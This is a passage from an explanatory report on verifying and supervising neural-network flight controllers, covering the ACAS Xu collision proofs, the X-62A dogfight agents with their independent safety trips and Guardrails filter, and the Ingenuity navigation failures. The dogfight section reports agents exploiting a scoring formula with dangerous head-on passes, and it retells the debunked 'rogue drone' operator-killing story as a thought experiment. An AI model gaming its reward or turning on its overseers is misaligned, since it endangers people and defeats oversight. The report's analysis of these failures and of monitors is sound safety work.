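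The proof about an intruder close ahead shows that a correct output may do little to keep aircraft apart. It covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the drone flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. They approach each other at a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the drone sideways by only about 22 feet in that time, so the aircraft still come within 500 feet of each other even though the network correctly advises a turn.

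The drone is safe only if the system started turning it much earlier and kept to a sensible direction. Each advisory changes the drone's position and helps determine which of the 45 networks gives the next advisory. A proof of safety therefore has to cover the closed loop, meaning the networks and the drone's motion together over time.

### Working backwards from a collision

Closed-loop verification can use forward or backward reachability. Forward reachability calculates everywhere the aircraft could go from a set of starting states. Backward reachability, which Chakraborty and Bansal used for TaxiNet, calculates which states could lead to unsafe ones. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), the forward method suits problems where the worst-case set of starting states is given, while the backward method identifies the states from which safety is guaranteed.

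*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) used the forward method to prove that simpler networks inspired by ACAS X were safe. The horizontal system had smaller networks, and both aircraft flew at fixed speeds. The analysis still took 227 hours of processor time.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the 45 networks are safe over their full range of speeds. They assumed perfect sensors, a drone that follows every advisory exactly and immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favour the system. They counted a state as unsafe if the aircraft were less than 500 feet apart horizontally and had lost vertical separation, and checked for this once a second. Each encounter had to start with the aircraft more than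 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active.

Their method has six steps:

1. Round the relative position, the speeds and the drone's heading to a grid before passing them to a network. The coarsest grid had steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The networks can then receive only a finite number of inputs, so a computer can simply run them on each one.
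2. Divide all the unsafe states into small sets. With 4 positions, 11 drone speeds, 12 intruder speeds, 240 headings, 5 previous advisories and 2 kinds of vertical motion, this gives 1,267,200 sets.
3. For each set, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. The drone's turn rate is constant during that second, so the calculation is exact.
4. Run the networks on every grid point in this earlier set, and discard the points where they would not have given the advisory that leads to the collision.
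5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, one second at a time. If no earlier states remain, the collision cannot happen. If one lies beyond 60,760 feet, a path leads from a legal start to a collision.
6. Replay that path with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft no longer collide, make the grid finer and start again.

The rounding makes the method independent of the networks' size and internal structure. On the simpler problem, with both speeds fixed, the method took 61 seconds to prove that a rounded version of the 45 networks was safe. Bak and Tran proved that, as the grid becomes finer, the procedure eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a real collision in the original system. A safety proof covers only the rounded system, not the networks as trained.

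### Collisions in ideal conditions

The attempt to prove safety over the full range of speeds failed within a minute. The method found paths that led to a collision, and they still did when the original networks ran without rounding.

In one case the system made a safe encounter dangerous. The intruder starts 61,462 feet away, almost directly behind the drone and a little to its left, at the same altitude. The drone flies at 114 feet per second (68 knots). The intruder flies at 1,100 feet per second (652 knots), on a heading 17 degrees to the right of the drone's.

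Suppose first that the drone flies straight on. Measured from the drone, the intruder starts 59,367 feet behind and 15,910 feet to the left. It gains 937.7 feet per second on the drone and moves to the right at 322.4. The closest distance is

(59,367 × 322.4 − 15,910 × 937.7) / √(937.7² + 322.4²) ≈ 4,260 feet.

Without advice from the networks, the intruder would cross the drone's track about 13,000 feet behind it and overtake it on the right, staying more than eight times the near-collision distance away. With the networks' advice, the encounter goes as follows.

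| Seconds from start | Distance apart (feet) | Advisory | Drone's turn to the right so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61,462 | Clear of conflict | 0° |
| 7 | 54,540 | Weak right | 0° |
| 33 | 28,880 | Weak right | 39° |
| 54 | 7,604 | Strong right | 70.5° |
| 58 | 3,418 | Weak right | 82.5° |
| 60 | 1,299 | Strong right | 85.5° |
| 61 | 254 | Strong right | 88.5° |

The drone turns right for 54 seconds, towards the side on which the intruder will pass, and ends up in the intruder's path. Simulation studies can obscure such a case because they usually evaluate a system by its risk ratio, which is the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A system can have a low risk ratio and still cause some collisions if it prevents many more.

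In another case, the two aircraft were already on course for a near collision. The drone flew at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The networks advised a weak right turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft still passed within 309 feet of each other. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might help. But a better advisory was available at the existing range. A strong left turn, started at the first alert and held, would have kept the aircraft more than a mile apart under the same assumptions.

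A third case involved a much slower intruder, flying at 390 feet per second, and lasted 159 seconds. Shortly before the collision, the advice switched from weak left to strong right. At that moment the intruder crossed directly behind the drone, where the angle that represents its direction jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. The network's input therefore changed abruptly, although the aircraft had barely moved relative to each other. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause.

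Random simulation would have struggled to find some of these encounters. When Bak and Tran drew starting states evenly from the whole operating range, with both aircraft at the same altitude, they found about 17 collisions per 1.5 million runs. Nearly all involved a slow drone and a very fast intruder. In 150 million such runs, none of the collisions involved an intruder slower than 928 feet per second. With aircraft at changing altitudes, they found only about one collision per 20 million runs.

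### The speeds at which safety was provable

Most of the collisions involved a slow drone, so Bak and Tran next assumed that the drone flew at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They also used a finer grid, with steps of 250 feet and 50 feet per second. After 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases, they proved that the rounded system was safe at those speeds. That range starts at about 590 knots, so the proof has little practical use for most drones.

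The safe range could not be extended far. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the method found another collision when the drone used the original networks. The drone flew at 964 feet per second, and the aircraft lost vertical separation after 75 seconds, when they were 498.5 feet apart, 1.5 feet less than the 500-foot limit. Assuming a slow intruder instead of a fast drone did not make the proof work either, as the 159-second encounter shows.

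### How far the finding applies

The networks came from an early prototype, so the collisions don't show that the standardised ACAS Xu is unsafe. The prototype gives only horizontal advice, whereas the full system can also advise a climb or descent, which would offer another way to avoid a collision in these encounters.

Some of the speeds are also higher than the ACAS Xu standard allows. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* gives the standard's ground speed limit as 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second. Bak and Tran used the networks' training range, which goes up to 1,200 feet per second. The intruder in the worked encounter exceeds the limit, but the one in the 159-second encounter stays within it, so speeds above the limit don't explain every failure.

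The simplifying assumptions do not weaken the finding in the same way, because they rule out other causes. A fast enough intruder can defeat any avoidance system by turning towards the drone, and a noisy sensor can spoil good advice, but here the intruder flew straight and the sensors were perfect. The fault therefore lay in the learned component's advice. It is less certain whether compression introduced the fault, because Bak and Tran do not report what the original table would have advised. The networks may have copied some of the bad advice from the table.

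### Repairing the networks

One remedy is to build the rounding into the finished system. The networks then behave like a large table, and a proof for the rounded version applies to the system that flies. Bak and Tran expect this to make the advice slightly less precise. With the rounding built in, engineers could prove the effect of a correction, but the rounding would not have prevented the collisions above, which also occurred in the rounded system.

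Another approach is to adjust the penalties. Julian and Kochenderfer found potentially unsafe encounters in their simpler systems when they allowed the aircraft a wider range of motion. They restored the safety guarantee either by adding penalties to the networks' scores during flight or by lowering the penalty for issuing an alert.

A more thorough approach keeps the parts of the table that the networks might get wrong. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes a 2021 design in which engineers divided the possible states into 304,000 boxes and used verification programs to check whether a network always agreed with the table inside each box. Where they could not confirm agreement, they stored the table's entries. In flight, the system uses the table's advice if the current state lies in a stored box, and otherwise runs the network. The stored entries took up at most 162 kilobytes,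 but the design covered only one pair of speeds and only aircraft that had already lost vertical separation.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, from the German Aerospace Center, applies the idea to simplified, openly available versions of the horizontal and vertical systems. Its networks reproduced the table in 99.65 per cent of horizontal states and 97.77 per cent of vertical ones, and stored entries cover the rest. The horizontal system needs about 5 megabytes. The vertical one needs about 230, nearly all of it for stored entries covering 2.23 per cent of its 36 million states. Both would fit in a current flight management computer with 512 megabytes of memory.

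Engineers have the complete table and can check every entry, so they train and test the network on the same data. They want it to memorise the table, whereas a network normally has to work on examples it was not trained on. Poor training only makes the stored part larger.

The guarantee holds only at the grid points, whereas the 2021 design covered whole boxes. The system rounds any state between grid points to the nearest one. The sizes come from reduced versions of the problem. A single network in the simplified horizontal system covers 53,792 states, while a comparable part of the full ACAS Xu problem would have about 1.2 billion.

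The hybrid is guaranteed to match the table, so it removes approximation error but repeats any bad advice the table contains. Proving that the aircraft stay apart still requires a closed-loop analysis like Bak and Tran's.

### ACAS X and closed-loop verification today

The systems that regulators have accepted use tables. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, gives only vertical advice, so its tables are smaller and conventional compression was enough. By October 2025 it had a published industry standard and an FAA technical order for manufacturers, but the rules still required TCAS. ACAS Xu has had joint American and European standards, DO-386 and ED-275, since December 2020. A helicopter version, ACAS Xr, is planned. The review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* treats neural compression as a research topic.

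Verifying single outputs has become much faster. In 2017, the proofs of one property took more than four days of computing in total. The *7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* still includes the ten Reluplex properties, split into 186 checks, and allows about two minutes for each check.

Closed-loop proofs have advanced more slowly. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) proved that some networks giving vertical advice are safe in level flight. It also found a network that unsafely reversed its advice, from climbing at 1,500 feet per minute or more to descending at that rate. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) combined forward and backward reachability and clearly outperformed earlier methods on a set of test problems. They note that backward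 analysis has received far less attention than forward analysis, partly because existing techniques scale poorly. *BernBRS* (November 2026) still calls backward analysis "notoriously difficult" and makes progress by using networks with a special mathematical structure.

Bak and Tran avoided much of this difficulty because their problem has few inputs and simple motion. Each added input multiplies the number of grid points, so a few more flight variables would require far more computation, and the method could not handle a camera image.

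## The X-62A, a fighter flown by learned pilots behind independent safety limits

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight controls. Neural networks have flown it since December 2022, and in September 2023 it fought a mock dogfight against an F-16 with a human pilot. Nobody had proved these networks safe, and a proof like Bak and Tran's for ACAS Xu was not feasible because a fighter's motion involves many more variables. The test team instead let the networks fly the aircraft within limits that work independently of them.

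### Simulated dogfights

The networks came from Air Combat Evolution, a DARPA programme to build trust in autonomous air combat. To lower the risk before real flights, DARPA held a competition in simulation, the AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams entered agents, programs that each flew a simulated F-16. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that the agent from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat the other seven agents and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to none.

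Lockheed Martin's agent came second and also beat a human pilot 5–0. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team built it. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network acts, receives points called a reward, and adjusts its weights to earn more. Designers don't show the network correct manoeuvres, so they can express what they want only through the reward and the practice situations they choose. Three networks learned different styles of fighting and issued stick, rudder and throttle commands 50 times per simulated second. Ten times a second, a fourth network chose which of the three controlled the aircraft.

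The simulator gave every agent the exact position, speed and attitude of both aircraft. An Air Force weapons school graduate who commentated on the final called the winner's aim "superhuman" but pointed out that no pilot in real combat has such perfect information (Aviation Today, 2020).

### Rewards that left out a safe distance

An agent scored by keeping its opponent within a cone 2 degrees wide in front of its nose. If d is the distance between the aircraft in feet, the damage was

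damage per second = (3,000 − d) / 2,500, for d between 500 and 3,000, and zero otherwise.

Aiming from 1,000 feet away therefore did four times as much damage per second as aiming from 2,500 feet. An aircraft lost when its damage reached the maximum or when it dropped below an altitude of 1,000 feet, but a near miss carried no penalty.

The Center for Public Integrity reported that in the early rounds, Heron's agent turned straight towards its opponent, fired as it closed in, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Air Force and Navy training contests normally bar pilots from coming within 500 feet of each other or facing each other directly.

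Lockheed Martin's reward functions show in more detail how such tactics arise. The two networks that specialised in shooting had this reward:

reward = − (angle off target / 180)^(4/9) + points for aiming − points for being aimed at − penalty for flying low.

The angle off target is the angle, in degrees, between the aircraft's nose and the opponent. The formula does not include the direction of approach, so these networks learned to attack from every side, including head-on. The third network did have a penalty for coming too close, but the penalty was meant to prevent overshooting and applied only when the agent was behind its opponent.

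These tactics were good under the competition's rules. The goal the designers set was wrong only for a real aircraft, because it left out a requirement that human pilots take for granted. More training on the same reward would only have made the agents better at these tactics.

Two other problems in the Lockheed Martin project had different causes. Each of the three fighting networks had learned to stay above the minimum altitude, but switching between them could still bring the aircraft too low, so the team gave the selecting network its own altitude penalty. The team also found that a network's outputs changed by about one part in a million when it ran on a different type of graphics processor. Over a fight with 50 commands a second, these differences sometimes grew large enough to turn a win into a loss. Pope and colleagues suspected rounding and trained the later networks on rounded numbers.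 Bezzecchi and colleagues warned of the same effect when engineers move a network to an avionics processor.

### The "rogue drone" story

In May 2023, a much more alarming example of a wrongly specified reward drew worldwide attention. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. He said the drone killed its operator when the operator refused permission to attack. When its trainers deducted points for killing the operator, he said, it destroyed the communication tower instead.

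None of this happened, even in simulation. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* reports that Hamilton later said he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run such an experiment, though he still considered the outcome plausible. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that the experiment had taken place.

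The story is therefore not evidence of how any system behaves. The head-on attacks are evidence, but of a far more ordinary failure, in which the agents exploited a gap in a scoring formula and had no operator to defy. The War Zone raised a useful engineering question when it asked why the imagined drone's designers would deduct points for attacking friendly forces instead of making such an attack impossible. A penalty only discourages an action during training. A separate device that blocks the action works whatever the network has learned, and the X-62A relies on such devices.

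### From the simulator to the aircraft

Between December 2022 and September 2023, agents from several organisations flew the X-62A at Edwards Air Force Base in California. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports 21 test flights and changes to more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The dogfights against the crewed F-16 came at the end. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, moved to offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

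The real tests thus also included head-on passes, but at twenty times the distance of the closest passes in the simulator. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*, the team had no formal verification methods for such systems. It trained the agents to follow combat training rules, avoid collisions and keep clear lines of fire, and tested whether they did. The Pentagon did not disclose who won.

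Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could disengage the AI. Kohler states that they never had to do so during the dogfights. This is encouraging but statistically weak evidence, because even if none of the 21 flights had needed an intervention, the true rate could still be as high as 13 per cent of flights at the 95 per cent confidence level. Kohler also does not report how often the automatic protections activated.

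The conditions were easier than combat in one important respect. Air Force test pilot Search (2025) explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that the agents did not have to find their opponent with radar or cameras. The other aircraft supplied its own position and motion, so the agents had much the same kind of information as in the simulator.

### Safety trips

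The X-62A's oldest layer of protection is a set of "safety trips" that predates the AI by more than two decades. The school has the aircraft because its computers can make it handle like a different one, and the trips guard against experiments that go wrong. The Air Current reports that the trips monitor more than 200 limits and that engineers proved the system in the late 1990s. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot.

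The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told The Air Current that things still look bad for a moment after a trip, "but then they slowly get better". When the aircraft received new computers in 2022 to run machine learning, the school left the trips unchanged, a decision Gray called "hugely important". Engineers could therefore rewrite the agents between flights without re-examining the part that protected the aircraft. Gray said no test was riskier than normal F-16 flying.

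The limits concern the aircraft's own condition. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, list examples:

- angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air
- sideslip, airspeed, roll angle and roll rate
- load factor, the force on the aircraft and pilot in multiples of normal gravity (g)
- how far and how fast the control surfaces move

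The limits are tighter than what an F-16 can survive, which gives the safety pilot room to recover. But they don't account for other aircraft or the edge of the test range, so an aircraft can stay within every limit and still hit another aircraft or leave the range.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Avoiding dangers outside the aircraft requires a monitor that predicts the aircraft's path. F-16s already carry one, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Flying into the ground is the leading cause of F-16 fatalities, partly because hard manoeuvres can disorient pilots or make them lose consciousness. Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain, and if it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up (summarised in Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*).

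This is the simplest form of run-time assurance, with the recovery manoeuvre as the backup controller. The monitor works regardless of why the aircraft is heading for the ground, so the same arrangement can supervise either an unconscious pilot or a neural network.

The main design question is when to act. Suppose an aircraft descends at speed v and the recovery gives it a steady upward acceleration a. The descent stops after v/a seconds, and the average speed during that time is v/2, so the height lost is

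v/a × v/2 = v²/2a.

An aircraft descending at 100 metres per second and accelerating upward at 30 metres per second squared loses 10,000/60, or about 167 metres, before it stops descending. The wings have to supply roughly 4 g, about 3 g to accelerate the aircraft upward and 1 g to cancel its weight. A monitor guarding an altitude floor must start the recovery at least 167 metres above it. If rolling level first takes one second, the aircraft needs another 100 metres. Doubling the descent speed quadruples the height lost in the pull-up to 667 metres.

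Starting a recovery too early also causes problems, because each unnecessary recovery takes control from a pilot who was handling the situation, possibly at a bad moment. Hobbs and colleagues quote a "do no harm" requirement from the development of Auto GCAS, under which the recovery itself must not injure the pilot or damage the aircraft.

### Filtering instead of switching

Auto GCAS and the safety trips leave the pilot or network in full control until the monitor takes over completely. That suits an emergency, but an agent that often flies near a limit would repeatedly lose control to the monitor. A filter makes smaller corrections and leaves the rest of the command unchanged.

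Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula h that is positive when the aircraft is safe and zero at the limit. For an altitude floor, h can be the height above it. The filter requires that

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h),

where α is a function that grows with h and is zero at the limit. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and at the limit it may not shrink at all. Among all the commands that satisfy this condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the pilot or network asked for. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, worked out such filters for keeping an aircraft away from other traffic and inside a geofence, a boundary drawn in the airspace, and demonstrated them in simulation.

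However, the mathematics holds only if the aircraft can deliver whatever the filter commands. With α(h) = h/2 per second, an aircraft 400 metres above the floor may descend at 200 metres per second, although it needs 667 metres to recover from that speed. The formula allows the descent because it relies on a much harder pull later. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that simply capping the commands at what the aircraft can do forfeits the formal guarantee.

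### How Guardrails calculates a safe command

Guardrails, the system that Singletary and colleagues designed, avoids this problem by basing the margin on a manoeuvre the aircraft can actually perform. It needs a model of the aircraft's motion, a function h for the limit, and a backup controller that leads to some condition known to be safe, such as level flight. Many times a second, it runs the model forward for T seconds as if the backup controller had just taken over. The safety margin for the current state x is

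H(x) = the smaller of: the lowest value of h anywhere on the predicted recovery path, and h_b at the end of the path,

where h_b is positive if the aircraft has reached the safe condition by then. The safe set is every state for which H(x) is zero or more. From any such state, the backup controller can bring the aircraft to safety without crossing the limit on the way.

Guardrails then mixes the pilot's command with the backup controller's:

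command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−β × H) inside the safe set.

The blending factor λ lies between 0 and 1, and the designers choose the constant β. Far from the limit, λ is almost 0 and the pilot flies normally. At the boundary of the safe set, λ is 1 and the backup controller has full control. Its recovery path from there by definition stays within the limit. This is the core of the proof that an aircraft behaving like the model never leaves the safe set.

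The altitude floor illustrates the effect. Suppose the aircraft is descending at 100 metres per second. The pilot commands 1 g, which maintains the descent, and the backup controller commands 4 g. The results below use an illustrative β of 0.02 per metre.

| Height above the floor | Lowest point of the predicted recovery | λ | Resulting command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 333 m above the floor | 0.001 | 1.0 g |
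| 300 m | 133 m | 0.07 | 1.2 g |
| 200 m | 33 m | 0.51 | 2.5 g |
| 167 m | 0 m | 1 | 4.0 g |

In flight, the growing pull would slow the aircraft's descent below 100 metres per second well before the last row. The aircraft would settle somewhere above the floor, with the pilot still partly in control.

The size of the safe set depends on the backup manoeuvre. If the designers chose a gentle pull of 10 metres per second squared, the recovery would use 500 metres, and Guardrails would start to intervene earlier. On the X-62A, the backup was a 180-degree level turn, which works for both altitude limits and geofences. At 200 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank, this turn has a radius of about 2.4 kilometres, so an aircraft flying straight at a geofence must start turning at least that far away.

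### Fourteen tests with a human at the controls

Guardrails flew on the X-62A between 9 and 20 September 2024 and completed 14 test points in five flights. A human pilot gave all the commands, so these flights did not test Guardrails with an AI agent. The aircraft can fly under AI control, and Singletary and colleagues present Guardrails as a supervisor for AI as well.

The human pilot who stood in for the learned one made the tests demanding, because he was told to break the limits on purpose. In the altitude tests, he pushed against a floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700 feet without crossing either. λ never reached 1, so he always kept some control, and λ fell quickly once he steered away from the limit. In the geofence tests, he flew straight at the boundary and, after Guardrails had turned the aircraft parallel to it, tried to roll back towards it. In one ten-minute experiment,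 he repeatedly tried to break a combination of a geofence, a floor and a load limit.

The reported success rate is 100 per cent, although the measured load exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g when the pilot pulled hard. For this limit, Guardrails only capped the command, assuming that the aircraft would follow it with a simple delay. The real control system is more complicated and overshot. An overshoot that small is harmless, but it means the guarantee that held in the model failed slightly in the aircraft.

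Guardrails had two other imperfections. When the pilot kept pushing against the floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as λ rose and fell. Guardrails also started to intervene rather far above the floor. A steeper blending function would reduce the bobbing but take more control away from the pilot near the limit, which the team had decided against.

These tests are only partial evidence that the limits would hold with a neural network in the pilot's place. The proof does not depend on who issues the commands, and deliberate attempts to break a limit strain the system more than most normal flying does. But a network can send 50 new commands a second, in patterns that a human hand would not produce, and small modelling errors like the one that caused the overshoot might matter more with such commands. Only flights with an agent in control can show whether they do.

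### Looking for unsafe commands with STPA

A filter can work as designed and still fail to protect the aircraft because of the systems it is connected to. Engineers use Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for such problems before flight. Hobbs and colleagues at the Air Force Research Laboratory applied it to "Have Leash", a hypothetical test in which a neural network steers a wingman into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. The wingman would be the X-62A or a specially equipped Learjet.

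The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as an injury or a damaged aircraft, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as two aircraft coming too close. They then draw a diagram of everything that gives commands or receives information. In Have Leash, the network sends its command to a filter that prevents collisions and geofence violations. The filtered command goes to a selector switch, which passes on either that command or the safety pilot's. An envelope monitor called the safety trips operates the switch.

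For each arrow in the diagram, the analysts then ask when it would be unsafe to give the command, to omit it, to give it too early or too late, or to apply it for too long or too short a time. They look for what could cause each unsafe case and write requirements to prevent it.

The filter might send a speed in feet per second to equipment that reads it as knots. A command of 400 knots would then be sent as 675, and the aircraft would try to fly 69 per cent too fast. Neither part is broken, so each would probably pass its tests alone. The remedy is to require both to use the same units and format.

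The filter might take longer than its time slot to calculate a safe command, so that a command to turn away comes after the aircraft has moved too close. The calculation must therefore always finish within part of the slot. For the same reason, a learned component's processing time matters as well as its accuracy.

The envelope monitor might not operate the switch when the aircraft passes a limit or the pilot requests control. In the Have Leash diagram, the pilot's request goes through the monitor, so a single fault there could disable both the automatic protection and the pilot's ability to take over. This would be a common-cause failure in a design that appears to have three separate layers. Hobbs and colleagues require the monitor to default to pilot control if it develops a fault, and to alert the pilot.

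Drawing the diagram also exposed gaps in the design, including several missing signals that would tell the crew what the network and the filter were doing. The design also let someone turn the filter off and back on when the wingman was already too close to the lead, and the filter might then have no safe command to give.

STPA produces requirements, not probabilities, and it depends on the analysts thinking of the right circumstances. Many of the Have Leash requirements are still loose, such as those for "reasonable" checks or an unspecified contingency plan. Hobbs and colleagues describe the requirements as a work in progress and leave acceptable rates of missed and unnecessary interventions to be set later.

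### Where the limits stop protecting

All of these layers depend on knowing where the aircraft is. In Have Leash, the network, the filter, the monitor and the crew all receive the same position reports. If those reports are wrong, the network may steer towards the lead aircraft and the filter, which uses the same reports, may not correct it. The study relies on the safety pilot to guard against this, because the pilot can check independently by looking out of the window.

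Combat would make bad data much more common. Search lists radar warning receivers that report threats that are not there, infrared cameras that lose their target against the sky, and the loss of GPS. Without GPS, an aircraft falls back on inertial navigation, whose position estimate can drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. After half an hour, the filter could be enforcing a geofence some 740 metres from its true location.

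The predicted recovery can be wrong even if the position is right. The Guardrails model treats the aircraft as a point, sets its angle of attack to zero and ignores wind. If a recovery planned at 30 metres per second squared achieved only 20, the aircraft would need 250 metres instead of 167 and would drop 83 metres below the floor. Singletary and colleagues say that filters based on very simple models have worked well on drones and walking robots, and the flights at Edwards support this. But the floor in those flights was an arbitrary altitude far above the desert, so a small breach would have hurt nobody. Extra margin helps guard against such errors, but it also causes more needless interventions.

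Hobbs and colleagues expect sensor noise to cause needless interventions too, by setting off the envelope monitor when the aircraft is near a limit but has not crossed it. In a test this only wastes a test point, but in a fight, losing control for a few seconds could be fatal. Designers of combat aircraft, unlike test teams, therefore have a motive to widen the limits.

A monitor enforces only the limits programmed into it. The Have Leash filter has no information about jet wash, the turbulent air behind the lead aircraft, and could steer the wingman into it while correctly preventing a collision. During some of the Guardrails flights the aircraft lost speed rapidly, because the system controlled altitude, position and load but not airspeed. Singletary and colleagues propose limits on angle of attack and pitch to deal with this. The AlphaDogfight rewards also left out something that mattered,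 but adding a missing limit is easier than training away a habit.

For now, the safety pilot covers most of these gaps when there is time. If the 1,200 miles per hour in the nose-to-nose passes was the aircraft's closing speed, then at 2,000 feet they were 1.1 seconds from meeting. A pilot needs a few tenths of a second to react and the aircraft needs longer to respond, which leaves little time to avoid a collision. At such ranges, safety depended mostly on the agents following the rules they had practised. The uncrewed combat aircraft now in test, which the Air Force pursued partly because of the X-62A's success, have no pilot on board to look out of the window.

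## Ingenuity, the Mars helicopter that lost its visual landmarks

Ingenuity was a 1.8-kilogram NASA helicopter that flew on Mars 72 times between April 2021 and January 2024. Radio signals take several minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, so nobody could take over during a flight. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built the helicopter, sent each flight plan in advance. On its last flight, Ingenuity crashed among sand ripples after its navigation system ran out of visible features to track.

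### Measuring motion with a camera, a laser and inertial sensors

Inertial sensors measured Ingenuity's acceleration and rotation. Software added up these measurements to estimate where the helicopter was, how fast it was moving and how far it was tilted. Small errors added up too, so the estimate would drift within seconds without correction. The software corrected it using a laser altimeter, which measured the distance to the ground 50 times a second, and a downward-facing camera, which took 30 pictures a second.

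NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by chief pilot Håvard Grip, explains how Ingenuity's software used each picture. The software read the picture's timestamp and predicted where features from earlier pictures, such as rocks, should now appear. It then found their actual positions and used the differences to correct its estimates.

For a level camera above flat ground, the relation between image shift, height and speed is

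speed = height × image shift / (f × time between pictures),

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. Suppose f is 300. A helicopter flying at 4 metres per second moves 13 centimetres between pictures, and from 10 metres up this shifts the ground by 4 pixels. From 5 metres up, the same shift would mean a speed of only 2 metres per second, so the camera cannot measure speed without the altimeter. It needs the inertial sensors as well, because tilting by one degree between pictures shifts the image by about 5 pixels, more than the flight itself does.

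The formula also shows why uneven ground causes errors. If the altimeter measures 10 metres but the tracked features lie on a crest one metre closer to the camera, the estimated speed is 11 per cent too high. At a measured height of 3 metres, the same one-metre difference makes the estimate 50 per cent too high.

*The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed with the Real-time Mode-aware Dataflow Model* (2025) describes how a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements, merged the three sources. In simplified form, each correction is

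new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction).

The weight K is close to 1 when the measurement is much more reliable than the prediction, and close to 0 when the measurement is much less reliable. Without any features, there is no camera measurement, and the estimate of sideways motion depends on the inertial sensors alone.

Engineers designed all of this by hand. The developers of the algorithm, called MAVeN, checked its accuracy in field trials on Earth with an engineering model of the helicopter, according to *Profiling Near-Surface Winds on Mars Using Attitude Data from Mars 2020 Ingenuity* (2024). MAVeN contained no learned component, so the crash was not a neural network failure. The crash still matters for learned vision, because a network cannot recover information that the picture does not contain. TaxiNet had similar trouble at the runway crossing that hid the painted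 lines.

A feature tracker can count the features it has found, which is an advantage over a network like TaxiNet. A low count serves as a warning, and TaxiNet's two output numbers cannot provide one like it.

### Flight 6 and the wrong timestamps

Ingenuity's navigation had already failed once, on 22 May 2021, for a different reason. The plan for Flight 6 was to climb to 10 metres, fly 150 metres southwest at 4 metres per second, and then fly two shorter legs. About 54 seconds into the flight, a glitch lost one picture. Losing one picture would have done little harm, since the next was due a thirtieth of a second later, but every later picture then had an inaccurate timestamp.

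The software was now comparing each picture with a prediction for the wrong moment. For example, if the timestamps were wrong by one frame while the helicopter was rolling at 30 degrees per second, features would appear about 5 pixels from their predicted positions. The filter corrected for errors that did not exist, the controller responded by tilting the helicopter, and the tilting produced new false errors. Ingenuity swayed back and forth for the rest of the flight, at times by more than 20 degrees, and its power consumption spiked. It still landed safely, within about 5 metres of the target.

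Grip credits two design decisions. One was to give Ingenuity a generous stability margin, the amount of error or delay a control loop can tolerate before its corrections make a disturbance grow. As an illustration, a loop that oscillates once per second at its limit and has a typical margin of 45 degrees, an eighth of a cycle, can tolerate an extra delay of an eighth of a second, or nearly four camera frames. Earlier flights had not needed all of Ingenuity's margin because the helicopter had behaved as expected.

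The engineers also decided to stop using the camera in the last part of the descent, so that a late correction could not disturb the landing. Once the software stopped using the pictures, the helicopter stopped swaying and levelled out. This worked because the pictures were adding false information. It could not have helped on Flight 72, when the pictures contained too little information.

### Flying beyond the design conditions

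JPL designed Ingenuity for up to five test flights in 30 days. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the vision system was meant for flat ground well textured with pebbles. These conditions were, in effect, its operational design domain. By January 2024 the helicopter had been flying for almost three years, had covered more than 30 times the planned distance, and was in a part of Jezero Crater with steep, relatively featureless sand ripples.

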